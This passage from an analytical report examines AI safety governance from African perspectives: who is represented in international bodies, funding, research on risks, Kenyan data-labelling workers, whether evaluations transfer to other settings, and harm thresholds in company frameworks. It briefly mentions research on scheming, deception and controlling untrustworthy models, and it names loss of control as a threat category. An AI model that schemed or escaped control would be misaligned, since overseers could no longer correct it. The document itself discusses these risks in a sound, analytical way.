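The rules that affect frontier models most directly come from much smaller groups. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Four days earlier the United States had announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for dealing with incidents. No African or European government is a party to either arrangement.

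AI companies make many decisions without involving any government. OpenAI wrote a definition of severe harm with a financial threshold that most African economies are too small to meet. According to Capital FM, Anthropic removed an account that one person had used to produce Kenyan political content on a large scale. A company in San Francisco was thus deciding what counted as abuse in Kenyan politics a year before an election, though many Kenyans would probably approve of the removal.

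In September 2026, Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic on responsible AI, research and applications. Whitehead (2026) notes in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* that the company had named Kenya in a threat report only days earlier. The declaration could give Kenyan officials a faster way to raise problems than any UN forum offers, but it is an agreement to cooperate, and Anthropic still writes its own rules.

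### African safety research and its funders

To have more influence over technical work, African countries need people who do it. Brookings names the ILINA Program in Nairobi, Action Lab Africa, and the MIND Institute at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg as existing hubs. The University of Cape Town has a hub for AI safety, peace and security, and organisers in Nigeria run introductory courses on alignment and governance for researchers and officials.

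The field is small enough that the same names keep appearing. Cecil Abungu of ILINA, whom Brookings listed as a doctoral student at Cambridge, co-wrote the Brookings brief on regional safety capacity and, with Ireri as lead author, the 2026 paper on African evaluations. Chinasa Okolo, who introduced the Brookings series on AI safety, also co-wrote the brief. Segun's survey has 25 authors, who appear to make up a large part of the field.

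Much of the money for AI work in Africa comes from abroad. A review of Kenya by the International Science Council (2026) found that most funding for AI research there still depended on foreign grants and multinational companies. The Global Center on AI Governance, which published Segun's survey, lists projects under the names of Google, Meta, the Gates Foundation and the philanthropic organisation Luminate. The three UN panel members from AI4D lead laboratories in African public universities, and IDRC, a Canadian government body that funds research in developing countries, counts them among its partners. *Kenya Launches AI, Emerging Technologies Committee to Draft National Policy* quotes an adviser at the British High Commission, who said Britain's role in Kenya's national AI policy was to finance the process and offer expertise where needed.

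There is evidence that funders do not control the results. Orembo sits on the Kenyan committee that Britain funds, and she has published a sharp criticism of the agenda that Britain's own safety institute follows. A subtler worry is that funders choose which projects exist. A researcher in Nairobi may be free to write what she likes about language models but unable to get funding to study welfare systems. She may also lose her job when a donor's priorities change. A new African council on public-interest AI, whose six members include the journalist John-Allan Namu, plans to advise philanthropists on what to fund. The council would not control the money, but it would be involved before projects are chosen.

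### Does influence come from building frontier models?

One reply to the complaint is that prejudice isn't involved. Countries and companies that build frontier models have influence because they control the models, and African countries have little because they don't build any. On this view, who gets invited depends on who builds the models, and people who complain about the invitations mistake a result for the cause.

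The participation figures give the reply some support, though they fit other explanations too.

| Body | African members | Share | How members were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | 3 of 28 countries | 11% | Invitation from Britain |
| Advisers to the safety report, 2024 | 3 of 30 national nominees | 10% | Nomination by countries invited to Bletchley |
| Network of safety institutes, 2026 | 1 of 10 members | 10% | Joined a network founded by the United States |
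| UN scientific panel, 2026, by nationality | 8 of 40 | 20% | Open call, with regional balance |
| UN scientific panel, 2026, by place of work | 3 of 40 | 7.5% | As above |

Africa's share stays near a tenth when a rich country draws up the list, and doubles when the selectors have to consider regional balance. The lower share could reflect a preference for countries with relevant expertise or a habit of inviting familiar partners, but the totals aren't enough to distinguish the two.

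Alliances seem to explain a good part of who gets into the network. It has no member from Latin America or South Asia, so Brazil and India are outside it while Kenya is inside, which makes prejudice against Africans in particular a poor explanation. Building frontier models doesn't explain membership well either. China builds them and isn't a member, while Australia, Kenya and Singapore are members but aren't home to leading frontier developers, and Singapore wrote one of the three papers. Once a country is in, the ability to test models seems to matter more for influence than the ability to build them.

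There are further exceptions at the UN. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue, and Costa Rica and Spain guided the resolution that created the panel, though none of the four is a leading AI power. But they influenced only procedure and wording, and the reply is much more convincing about decisions on the models themselves. The United States could vote against the panel and reject South Africa's G20 text without losing any control over what its companies release, while Senegal has no comparable way to refuse.

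Even where the reply is right about causes, it doesn't justify the result. A company's ownership of a model explains why the nurse in Kumasi has no say over it, but whether she should have a say depends on the principles of affectedness and consent. Under those principles, most Belgians and Peruvians have a similar complaint. Africans have a stronger one to the extent that they are more exposed to the harm or have fewer ways to obtain a remedy.

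The response to good safety tests from an African team would help show how much prejudice contributes to Africa's limited influence. If influence depends on capability, other institutes should soon use the team's results and ask it to write guidance, as Singapore's institute now does. If evaluators elsewhere ignored sound tests from Africa but adopted similar work from Canada or France, Africa's lack of frontier models would be a much less convincing explanation.

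## African needs and the risks that safety research studies

Segun and colleagues group the risks that an African testing team could test for under the three headings of the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Misuse is when someone deliberately uses AI to do harm. Malfunction is when a system fails at its task. Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through an economy or a society, and they can arise even when every system works as its makers intended. African cases fit these headings fairly easily, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

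### Misuse, malfunction and systemic risk

Segun and colleagues' examples of misuse include police cameras with facial recognition in Uganda, deepfakes of women in politics, and Ghanaian fraudsters imitating a victim's relatives to get mobile money. One of their better-documented examples comes from Ghana's presidential election of December 2024. OpenAI reported two months later that it had banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write articles and comments meant to influence the vote. Outsiders cannot verify what OpenAI says the accounts did, and Segun and colleagues cite no evidence that the posts changed anybody's vote.

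Another election example has weaker evidence. Segun and colleagues write that AI-altered audio clips and social media bots worsened ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election, but they cite a BBC article whose title is about misinformation on academic qualifications. Iluobe and Selvan repeat the example and cite Segun and colleagues for it, so both papers rely on the same BBC article.

The malfunction case concerns automated moderation at Meta, which owns Facebook. According to Segun and colleagues, 77% of the posts the system flagged in the Middle East and North Africa in 2020 were flagged in error, and users lost legitimate posts. In Ethiopia, the system instead missed hate speech, incitement and violent content during the Tigray war. The 77% figure covers a region that extends well beyond Africa, and Segun and colleagues give no error rate for Ethiopia.

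Segun and colleagues give outsourced office work as an example of systemic risk. Kenya's industry association counts almost two million digital workers, and outsourcing brings about $200 million into Ghana's economy. Much of this work is routine, such as answering customers' questions, and companies can increasingly automate it. The African telecoms company MTN already uses a chatbot for customer queries, and Segun and colleagues say this has affected the number of call-centre staff, but not by how much. There is good evidence that these jobs are exposed to automation, but little about how many have been lost. Their environmental example is the Agbogbloshie dump in Accra, which receives an estimated 15,000 tons of electronic waste and where informal recyclers risk their health. The survey includes no estimate of how much of that waste comes from AI hardware.

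Few of these cases involve frontier AI. Uganda's police were using facial recognition two years before ChatGPT existed, and a moderation filter is a far simpler system than a chatbot. Segun and colleagues define AI safety as a field concerned with frontier models, so their map includes harms that fall outside their own definition. It also lists kinds of harm without estimating how often they occur or how many people they affect, so a funder could use it to check for gaps in a research programme but not to rank priorities.

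### One error, two kinds of risk

Orembo's distinction between model risks and deployment risks cuts across these headings. She counts language failures as deployment risks, along with discrimination, surveillance, and automated decisions that people cannot challenge. But her example of a mistranslation about antibiotics fits both categories.

When a model translates "antibiotic" as "insecticide", the error is in the model, and a tester in London who spoke the language could find it. Whether the error hurts anyone depends on the clinic. A pharmacist who knows both languages would probably catch the wrong word, but a clinic that had replaced its interpreter with the translation app might give the patient the wrong instruction. Orembo doesn't say that any patient came to harm. Developers could prevent such harm by improving the model, and the clinic could prevent it by keeping the interpreter.

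An automated welfare system that allows no appeal could make every calculation correctly under the rules its designers were given, and someone who lost money because their records were wrong would still have no way to get it back. No test of the model would reveal this problem, because the fault is in the procedure around it.

The setting also affects the dangers that safety institutes do study. Segun and colleagues note that AI programming tools can find weaknesses in government websites, many of which are poorly secured. The same hacking ability would do more damage to a ministry with two IT staff than to a large American bank. The distinction is therefore more useful for deciding who should fix a problem than for sorting harms into two groups. A safety institute that leaves everything outside the laboratory to others will underestimate model risks too.

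More broadly, Orembo argues that common safety measures depend on many conditions that are often taken for granted. A company's transparency report helps when a regulator can act on it and a newspaper can publicise what it reveals. Working courts, steady electricity and formal employment that leaves records also help. Without these, the report may change nothing. This is a good reason to test a safety measure together with the institutions that are supposed to enforce it, though, as Orembo says, those institutions vary greatly among African countries.

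### What safety researchers publish

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) uses counts of papers to examine whether the field neglects certain harms, a claim that critics usually support with examples. The study, written with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute in New York, covers 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences deal with machine learning, three with language processing and three with AI ethics.

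A language model classified each paper as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, based on its title and abstract. In a second, more detailed pass, another model removed papers for which safety or ethics was only a side issue, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. It also recorded each remaining paper's methods, whether the abstract mentioned harm to people, and how the abstract treated race.

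Safety papers grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Of the 254 papers across both fields that dealt substantially with race, three described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

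Part of this result follows from the definitions. Silva defined safety narrowly, as work on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe in highly capable systems, because companies' own safety policies use the word that way. Under the instructions, papers on social bias in language models counted as ethics unless they treated it mainly as a frontier safety problem. Silva acknowledges this and gives more weight to measures that don't depend on the label, such as the words abstracts use to describe the harm, which support the same result. Several papers found that filters for toxic language treat racialised users unfairly, especially speakers of African American English. These papers presented the problem as an ethical one, even though the filters are safety measures.

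A model from a different developer labeled a sample of the same papers, and its labels for which abstracts named Black communities almost always matched the study's. A human check of the mismatches found that the study had missed a few papers that named them, so its count of 77, all in ethics, is a minimum.

The study is about race and doesn't measure attention to Africa. A paper on getting a chatbot to misbehave in Amharic would not have counted unless its abstract named a Black community. The category closest to Africa is "Global South and decolonial perspectives", with 42 papers, about 1% of the ethics total. The count also leaves out journals, workshops, preprints and company reports, so it would not have included the white paper by Segun and colleagues.

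Silva found that only 28 safety papers (1.3%) dealt mainly with controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. This is evidence against the claim that far-fetched catastrophes dominate safety research. Nearly three-quarters of the papers were about interpreting a model's internal workings, attacking it to find weaknesses, or training it to behave better. Some of that work may help to prevent catastrophes, and companies publish other work outside these conferences. But the conferences themselves have too few studies of AI-assisted pandemics to crowd out studies of African clinics. Most researchers there study models and give little attention to the people the models might harm, whether in a pandemic or in a clinic.

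### What governments say they need

Identifying African needs is harder than showing what a conference omits, but governments are one obvious source. Iluobe and Selvan collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements on AI that ten African governments and the African Union (AU) issued between 2023 and 2026. They also read the AI strategies of the AU and of individual countries. They give the number of these countries as twelve in their introduction but list thirteen in their method section and table.

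They read every document and rated it by hand, because they considered the collection too small and too varied for automated text analysis. For strategies they recorded four things:

- tone, which could be enthusiastic, instrumental (AI as a tool that needs managing) or cautious
- emphasis on development
- attention to safety and risk
- depth, meaning how specific the document is about institutions, monitoring and enforcement

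They sorted the speeches into three postures. Development champions present AI as a source of growth and say little about risk. Governance advocates stress ethics and regulation. Strategic balancers combine ambitious development plans with substantial discussion of risk.

| Government or body | Tone of strategy | Safety in strategy | Tone of speeches | Safety in speeches | Posture in speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
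| Nigeria | Instrumental | High | Enthusiastic/instrumental | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Morocco | Cautious | High | Cautious | High | Governance advocate |
| Ethiopia | Instrumental | Medium-high | Enthusiastic | Low | Development champion |
| Ghana | Enthusiastic | Medium-high | Enthusiastic | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Kenya | Instrumental | Medium-high | Instrumental | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
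| Rwanda | Instrumental | Medium-high | Instrumental | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| African Union | Instrumental | Medium-high | Instrumental | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| South Africa | Cautious | Medium | Mixed | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Enthusiastic | Low | Enthusiastic | Low | Development champion |
| Zambia | Instrumental | Low | Enthusiastic/instrumental | Low | Development champion |
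| Benin | Instrumental | Low | – | – | – |
| Egypt | Enthusiastic | Low | – | – | – |
| Mauritania | Instrumental | Low | – | – | – |
| Senegal | Enthusiastic | Low | – | – | – |
| Uganda | – | – | Enthusiastic | Low | Development champion |

The table leaves out two ratings that hardly vary. Emphasis on development is high everywhere except in Morocco's speeches, where it is medium. Depth is rated substantive for every strategy except Mauritania's, which is rated moderate.

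These ratings clearly show that development dominates, but they give weaker support to Iluobe and Selvan's conclusion that safety is neglected, since seven of the thirteen national strategies score medium or higher on safety. Politicians seem to talk about risk less than their officials write about it. Of the nine countries with ratings for both strategies and speeches, four score lower in speeches, one scores higher and four score the same. The gap is widest in Ethiopia, where the strategy covers safety at some length but the prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

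Iluobe and Selvan find that when governments discuss AI risk, they almost always mean proximate safety, which covers present problems such as disinformation, biased algorithms and breaches of privacy. They rarely mean structural safety, which covers long-term dangers such as the concentration of power in a few companies or states, the erosion of democratic control, and advanced systems that pursue the wrong goals. Iluobe and Selvan suggest that governments focus on proximate problems because these fit existing regulators' duties and have identifiable victims, sometimes including politicians who appear in deepfakes.

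The table can't confirm this finding, because its single safety rating covers both kinds of risk. The two kinds also overlap. Iluobe and Selvan say governments overlook the concentration of power, but they credit Kenya's strategy with discussing data colonialism and the power of platforms, which are closely related to it. Their finding of near-absence is most convincing for risks from frontier systems themselves, such as the loss of human control.

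Iluobe and Selvan rated thirty-five documents from eleven sources, about three per source. They chose documents from occasions on which AI was the main subject, and were limited to languages they could handle. They do not report checking whether a second reader would have given the same ratings. The governments in the sample have done more on AI than most in Africa, so Iluobe and Selvan think attention to safety is probably lower elsewhere on the continent.

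The Global Index on Responsible AI, which several of Segun's co-authors helped to produce, also found little safety activity in Africa. It covered 138 countries and counted laws and policies, other government actions, and initiatives by non-government groups that addressed the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI. Researchers found at least one of these in 11 of the 41 African countries assessed, and Kenya was the only one with all three. Africa's average score in this area was the lowest of any region. The data run from November 2021 to November 2023, before the AU's strategy, South Africa's draft policy framework of 2024 and Nigeria's strategy of 2025, so the number of African countries with such activity is probably higher in late 2026.

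The AU's 2024 strategy goes beyond technical standards and an annual conference. As quoted by Segun and colleagues, it calls for agile rules on the dangers of "advanced and complex AI Systems", which would include frontier models. It also calls for an expert group on AI's effects on peace and security, which the AU has since appointed. Segun and colleagues found less in the strategy on technical measures, such as ways to detect the disinformation it warns about.

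Governments can also protect people through laws that don't mention AI safety. Segun and colleagues count 36 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. A Zambian regulator could use such a law against a lender that misuses customers' data, if it has the staff to enforce it. Many countries enforce these laws weakly.

### Who writes the strategies

A national strategy isn't always a government's own account of what its people need. According to Just Security's *Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No*, Nigeria developed its strategy at a workshop created jointly with Google, Meta and Microsoft. The strategy was, by its own description, guided by a Google report that recommends "cloud-first" policies. Google, which sells cloud services, also committed $2.1 million to help carry out the strategy. Germany's development agency and the World Economic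 Forum worked on Rwanda's policy, and UNESCO helped with Zimbabwe's, with funding from an American foundation.

A strategy prepared with outside help can still be sincere, and Nigeria's does address safety. Iluobe and Selvan gave it their highest safety rating, partly because it contains a formal framework for assessing risk. But company involvement could explain why some subjects get more space than others. Just Security mainly objects to the word "development", which governments use both to welcome foreign technology companies and to complain about dependence on them. It recommends naming specific harms and remedies instead, such as psychological care for people who moderate violent content.

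In an essay for Africa Is a Country, Nyamnjoh and Timcke ask who is at the centre of each account of Africa's AI future. Plans for leapfrogging centre on the state official who has to deliver growth. Warnings about surveillance and bias centre on the people exposed to them, and critics of data colonialism focus on workers and communities whose labour and data enrich others. Advocates of sovereignty tend to assume that the state will use its control to benefit the public. Each account leaves people out. The warnings, for instance, can make Africans seem only to need protection, with no part in designing the technology.

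According to Just Security, Kenya's government sees companies that outsource AI work to the country as investors creating jobs for young people. Some workers in those jobs have gone to court.

### Kenyan data workers

Writers often cite two groups of Kenyan workers as evidence that AI development harms people, and some accounts treat them as one group. Just Security combines one group's wage with the other's diagnoses when it writes that more than 140 workers developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from labelling traumatic material for OpenAI, for as little as $1.32 an hour.

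The first group labelled text for OpenAI. In January 2023, TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* reported that the company had used outsourced Kenyan workers to make ChatGPT less toxic. They labelled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, which OpenAI used to train a system to detect such material. Their employer was Sama, a San Francisco company with staff in Kenya, Uganda and India. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023) gives their pay as $1.32 to $2 an hour and reports that OpenAI confirmed that Kenyan workers helped build the tool.

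The second group moderated content for Facebook, which exposed them to videos of murders, suicides and the sexual abuse of children. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that Dr Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, diagnosed more than 140 of them with PTSD and other conditions. A law firm filed his reports with Nairobi's labour court on 4 December 2024, in a case against Meta and Sama's Kenyan company. In an affidavit quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Kanyanya said many of the moderators were still in a precarious emotional state about a year after they stopped the work.

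Sama employed both groups at similar pay, which probably explains the confusion. D+C, a magazine on development policy, puts the after-tax pay of Sama's local employees on the Facebook work at about $1.46 an hour. Reading descriptions of child abuse for a living may well injure people too, so the distinction between the groups doesn't clear OpenAI. But the medical evidence from the moderators' case can't show how many of OpenAI's labellers were injured by their work. It also can't show how common PTSD is among all moderators, because lawyers submitted the reports to support a lawsuit.

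The labelling was safety work. People in Kenya read large amounts of abusive text, and millions of ChatGPT users saw less abuse as a result. The case fits poorly into the classifications that African researchers use, because the harm came from building a safeguard, before any customer used it, and not from a dangerous ability of the model or a failure of deployment. Segun and colleagues discuss jobs that automation may destroy but not the conditions of people who label data for AI. According to Just Security, the AU's strategy doesn't mention these workers.

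In September 2024 Meta lost an appeal in which it had argued that moderators could not sue it in Kenya over mass dismissals (Musambi, 2024, *Appellate court rules that Meta can be sued in Kenya*). Orembo's warning about weak institutions therefore applies to some Kenyan institutions more than others. The courts were prepared to hear a case against one of the world's largest companies, but the country's labour rules had not prevented the harm that the workers allege.

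### Frontier risks and electricity

Some African researchers object that the complaint gives frontier risks too little weight. In 2024, Cecil Abungu and four co-authors published *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. Segun and colleagues cite the paper for the view that a country's low use of AI doesn't make the risks less urgent, and that scarce resources may make them more severe.

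People in Chad could catch an engineered disease without ever having used a chatbot. If African hospitals ran out of beds and oxygen sooner than those elsewhere, an estimate that spread a pandemic's deaths evenly over the world would understate Africa's share. Assuming equal harm everywhere would also understate the damage from an attack on a payment system in a country with few engineers who could restore it.

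There is still little African evidence of such severe misuse. Segun and colleagues worry about armed groups such as Boko Haram and al-Shabaab, and cite an archive of more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated material from terrorists and violent extremists. They don't say how much of it came from Africa, and publishing propaganda is very different from making a weapon. With pandemics, though, waiting for African evidence would mean waiting until one had happened.

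Orembo accepts that frontier risks are legitimate, so this objection is mostly about proportion. It is a more serious challenge to governments that hardly mention these risks. Iluobe and Selvan argue that infrastructure and standards are hard to change once countries have adopted them, so a government that waits will have fewer choices. A minister in Lusaka might reasonably decide not to spend time on the conduct of a laboratory in California, because she has no influence over it. But she could still improve disease surveillance or the security of government networks, which would be worth doing even if AI never caused a catastrophe.

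Tony Elumelu, a Nigerian businessman and philanthropist, objects from the other direction. Iluobe and Selvan quote him as saying in 2025 that Africa shouldn't even talk about AI while people on the continent lack ordinary electricity. Taken literally, this is as much a criticism of governments that promise to skip stages of development with AI as of safety researchers who worry about rogue models. It also applies less to countries such as Egypt and Morocco, where nearly everyone already has electricity.

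A more moderate version treats safety as a luxury that poor countries can put off. Iluobe and Selvan reply that disinformation, surveillance and job losses are already happening. That is a good answer, because people who have no electricity at home can still appear in a police camera database or suffer violence stirred up by posts that Facebook's filters missed. But Iluobe and Selvan don't estimate what governments would have to give up to deal with these problems. An official who spends a month on AI standards can't spend that month on rural power lines, and in a small ministry that may be a real loss.

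The need for better infrastructure and the need for safe AI sometimes coincide. Segun and colleagues point out that power cuts can interrupt a diagnostic system while a patient depends on it. In a hospital where that happens every week, a reliable power supply may improve AI safety more than another test of the model would.

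## Whether safety tests made elsewhere hold in Africa

A safety result is portable if it still holds in a setting other than the one where it was obtained. A hospital that loses power every week, for example, is very different from the laboratories where companies test their models. Every result depends on its setting to some degree, and *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) defines an evaluation as assessing a system's output "in a specific context and under specific constraints". Ireri and colleagues argue that most safety evaluations assume Western conditions and therefore miss some of the ways AI could cause severe harm in Africa. They support this with reasoning and infrastructure figures, but they ran no tests of their own.

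### Two traps

Ireri and colleagues borrow two terms from a 2019 paper on fairness by Andrew Selbst and colleagues. Testers fall into the framing trap when they examine a program's answers without the people, equipment and institutions around it. They fall into the portability trap when they assume a tool that worked in one society will work in another. The framing trap makes the portability trap harder to notice. Suppose a medical assistant passes a test in which doctors read its complete answers on a screen. In a clinic where the connection often drops, a nurse may see the recommended drug but not the warning that follows it. A tester who never thought about the connection would have no reason to check whether the result depended on it.

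Nobody can test every combination of user, language and setting. Ireri and colleagues quote two other researchers who ask how anyone could be confident after exploring a hypothetical 0.001% of the possible interactions. Ireri and colleagues answer that nobody could be, and that testers should at least cover a wider range of conditions. They accept that the problem probably extends beyond Africa, and the same argument would apply to Bolivia or Nepal.

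Their more specific argument is about infrastructure. They call a system inherently critical if its failure does direct harm, and externally critical if its failure spreads to other systems, as when a power cut stops a hospital's lights, water pump and internet connection. They argue that many African systems are critical in both ways and short of resources. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, and the World Health Organization considers 4.45 necessary for universal health coverage. These figures show that conditions differ, but not how much the differences would change any test result. They are also averages, and a hospital in Johannesburg may be more like one in Leeds than like a village clinic in Chad.

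Tests of a model's abilities should hold in Africa. A model that can write working attack software in a London test can also write it for a user in Nairobi. Tests of whether it refuses are less certain to hold, because the user may ask in a language that the testers never tried. Contextual evaluations, which examine what happens once people act on a model's answers, depend most on the setting.

### From a model to deaths in clinics

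The most concrete example Ireri and colleagues give is primary health care. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries, partly to make up for staff shortages. Africa has more than 160 public health emergencies a year, most of them infectious diseases, but only about 1% of the world's health data comes from African countries. Clinics could therefore end up using a model on patterns of disease that neither its developers nor its testers had included.

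Ireri and colleagues analyse such cases as a combination of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. The hazard is the source of danger, in this case wrong advice about an unfamiliar pattern of illness. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the danger do harm, such as a nurse having no doctor to consult. Exposure is where the two meet, in this case the clinics and patients that rely on the model. Harm requires all three, so a health ministry could reduce it by demanding a better model, keeping a second clinician on call, or starting with twenty clinics instead of a thousand.

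Ireri and colleagues illustrate the point with malaria. From 1955 the World Health Organization ran a global eradication programme that changed little from place to place. It succeeded in many regions but failed in much of Africa, where weak health services still had to treat existing cases while the money went to eradication. According to a history of the programme they quote, it was clear at the outset that no one had a workable approach to malaria in tropical Africa. The example concerns a remedy rather than a test, so it is only indirect evidence about safety tests, but it does show that experts can go ahead with a programme even when they know they lack a workable approach for some of the places it covers.

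Ireri and colleagues don't estimate how many patients could die, but their threshold for severe harm is thousands of deaths or grave injuries. As an illustration, suppose each of the 1,000 clinics sees 40 patients a day on 25 days a month. Together they would hold three million consultations in three months. Bad advice would kill 2,000 people in that time if it caused a death in one of every 1,500 consultations. That is a terrible record for a medical tool, but it amounts to only two deaths per clinic. A nurse who had seen 3,000 patients might attribute both deaths to illness, and the pattern would appear only if someone combined the clinics' records.

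In an epidemic, far fewer errors could cause as many deaths. A hundred nurses working alone would probably diagnose the first cases differently, and some would be right. If they all consulted the same model, they might all mistake the disease for malaria in the same week.

One objection is that African doctors also learn from foreign textbooks and trials. Ireri and colleagues reply that clinicians adapt to the place where they work, while a model may not do so without deliberate training and testing. That is plausible, but some patients may have no doctor at all, and for them even a mediocre assistant could save more people than it harmed. A test made elsewhere can therefore underestimate a system's benefit as well as overestimate it. Comparing similar clinics with and without the assistant would show which error was larger.

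### When harm counts as severe

Ireri and colleagues count a danger as a severe AI risk only if it also meets two conditions, amplification and suddenness. Amplification means the harm would not have reached the threshold without frontier AI. They take the idea from the "but-for" test that courts use to decide liability, and they make it strict so that money goes where AI is the main source of danger. If nurses without the assistant would also have missed the epidemic, the deaths would not count.

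Read literally, this condition excludes some cases in which AI contributed to many additional deaths. Suppose ethnic violence would have killed 3,000 people without AI, and AI-written propaganda raised the toll to 6,000. The case would fail the test because the violence would have passed the threshold anyway. Counting only the additional deaths would solve the problem.

The requirement that harm be sudden excludes harm that builds up slowly. Ireri and colleagues give the example of 1,000 deaths over a decade, which they would treat as a social effect of AI and study by other methods. Wrongful exclusion from credit would be excluded for the same reason, as would most of the cases in Orembo's complaint. The paper by Ireri and colleagues therefore supports the demand that people who study catastrophes look at Africa, but gives much less support to the demand that safety bodies study everyday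 harms.

They base their casualty thresholds on recent African disasters. Côte d'Ivoire's crisis after the 2010 election killed at least 3,000 people in five months, and attacks in the Ethiopian town of Axum in November 2020 killed hundreds in about a day. The thresholds are thousands of people dead or gravely injured over months, or hundreds within weeks. But the definition they finally recommend to evaluators includes only the first threshold, which would leave out an attack like the one in Axum. Evaluators who use this definition should probably restore the second.

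### Thresholds in dollars and in shares of GDP

The sources disagree more about money, and some of the texts that Ireri and colleagues compare have since changed. They take Anthropic's figure of hundreds of billions of dollars from the first version of its policy, published in 2023. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), defines catastrophic risk without a number and gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. The ruin of one small African economy would be unlikely to meet this definition. Anthropic deals with legal thresholds in separate documents.

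OpenAI now has two financial thresholds for harm. Its *Preparedness Framework* still uses hundreds of billions of dollars, and OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used this framework to classify a new model in September 2026, although Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had reported in August that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, has a financial threshold at least a hundred times lower.

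The figures for the two American states come from Ireri and colleagues, who cite a 2025 bill for New York. Mondaq reported in April 2026 that the state had finalised the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final law's figures may differ from the bill's.

| Text | Deaths or injuries | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
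| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | More than 50 dead | $1 billion from a single incident |
| Anthropic, first policy, 2023 | Thousands dead | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic, policy of July 2026 | No number in the definition | No number in the definition |
| California law, 2025 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| New York bill, 2025 | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
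| Ireri and colleagues, 2026 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | 5% of a country's GDP |

Five per cent of GDP reaches $100 billion only in a $2 trillion economy, and no African economy is that large. In a $20 billion economy, it is $1 billion. The next table applies the thresholds to Kenya and to São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy, with Britain for comparison. The GDP figures are the World Bank figures that Ireri and colleagues used in early 2026.

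| | Kenya | São Tomé and Príncipe | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | $130 billion | $822 million | $3.6 trillion |
| A loss of $100 billion as a share of GDP | 77% | about 122 times GDP | 2.8% |
| A loss of $1 billion as a share of GDP | 0.8% | 122% | 0.03% |
| 5% of GDP | $6.5 billion | $41 million | $180 billion |

For Kenya, the 5% threshold is far below OpenAI's older one but more than six times as high as California's. If a failure of the payment system cost Kenyans $3 billion, the loss would exceed California's threshold but fall below the one designed for Africa. Ireri and colleagues cite the American laws as precedents for revising thresholds, but they don't discuss this result. For São Tomé, only the 5% threshold is useful, because a loss of $1 billion is more than the country produces in a year.

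The relative threshold is fairer than a single very large sum. A loss of $50 billion would be 1.4% of British GDP and 38% of Kenya's, yet neither would count as severe under OpenAI's older threshold. In Britain, the 5% rule would set the threshold at $180 billion, near the bottom of OpenAI's range. The rule would therefore provide roughly the protection that OpenAI's threshold already gives a country of Britain's size.

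The choice of 5% is less well supported. Ireri and colleagues say it is low enough for recovery to be likely and high enough to exclude lesser risks, but they leave it open to revision and don't test it against past economic shocks. To show that a $200 billion loss would hurt Kenya more than Britain, they subtract it from each country's foreign reserves ($10 billion for Kenya and $175 billion for Britain). Their conclusion is surely right, but the calculation is less exact than it looks because governments don't pay for all economic damage out of foreign reserves.

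A threshold based on each country's GDP can also miss harm that crosses borders. A failure that cost Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Rwanda 4% of GDP each would not count as severe in any of them. A threshold of $1 billion or 5% of GDP, whichever is smaller, would cover that case, the Kenyan payment failure and a disaster in São Tomé. It would also mean more work for developers, who might have to consider a $41 million bank fraud in São Tomé.

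Ireri and colleagues don't adjust the number of deaths for a country's population, and they are right not to. The harm of losing a dollar depends on how much money people have left, but a death in Nigeria is just as serious as a death in a country with fewer people.

Lowering the financial threshold might change less than the dispute suggests. OpenAI's older definition requires either thousands of deaths or the financial loss, so a pandemic that killed thousands of Africans already counts. The choice of which dangers to study matters more. OpenAI's newer framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Bad advice in a clinic fits none of these categories, however many people it kills. Companies choose what to study partly through threat models, which describe who or what could cause harm and how. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier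 Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group approves the company's threat models and that no third party validates them. A researcher who wanted OpenAI to test for harm from bad clinical advice would probably achieve more by getting that harm into the threat models than by getting the financial threshold lowered.

### Threat modelling with little money or connectivity

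Ireri and colleagues review four ways to build threat models, each of which could be applied to the clinics:

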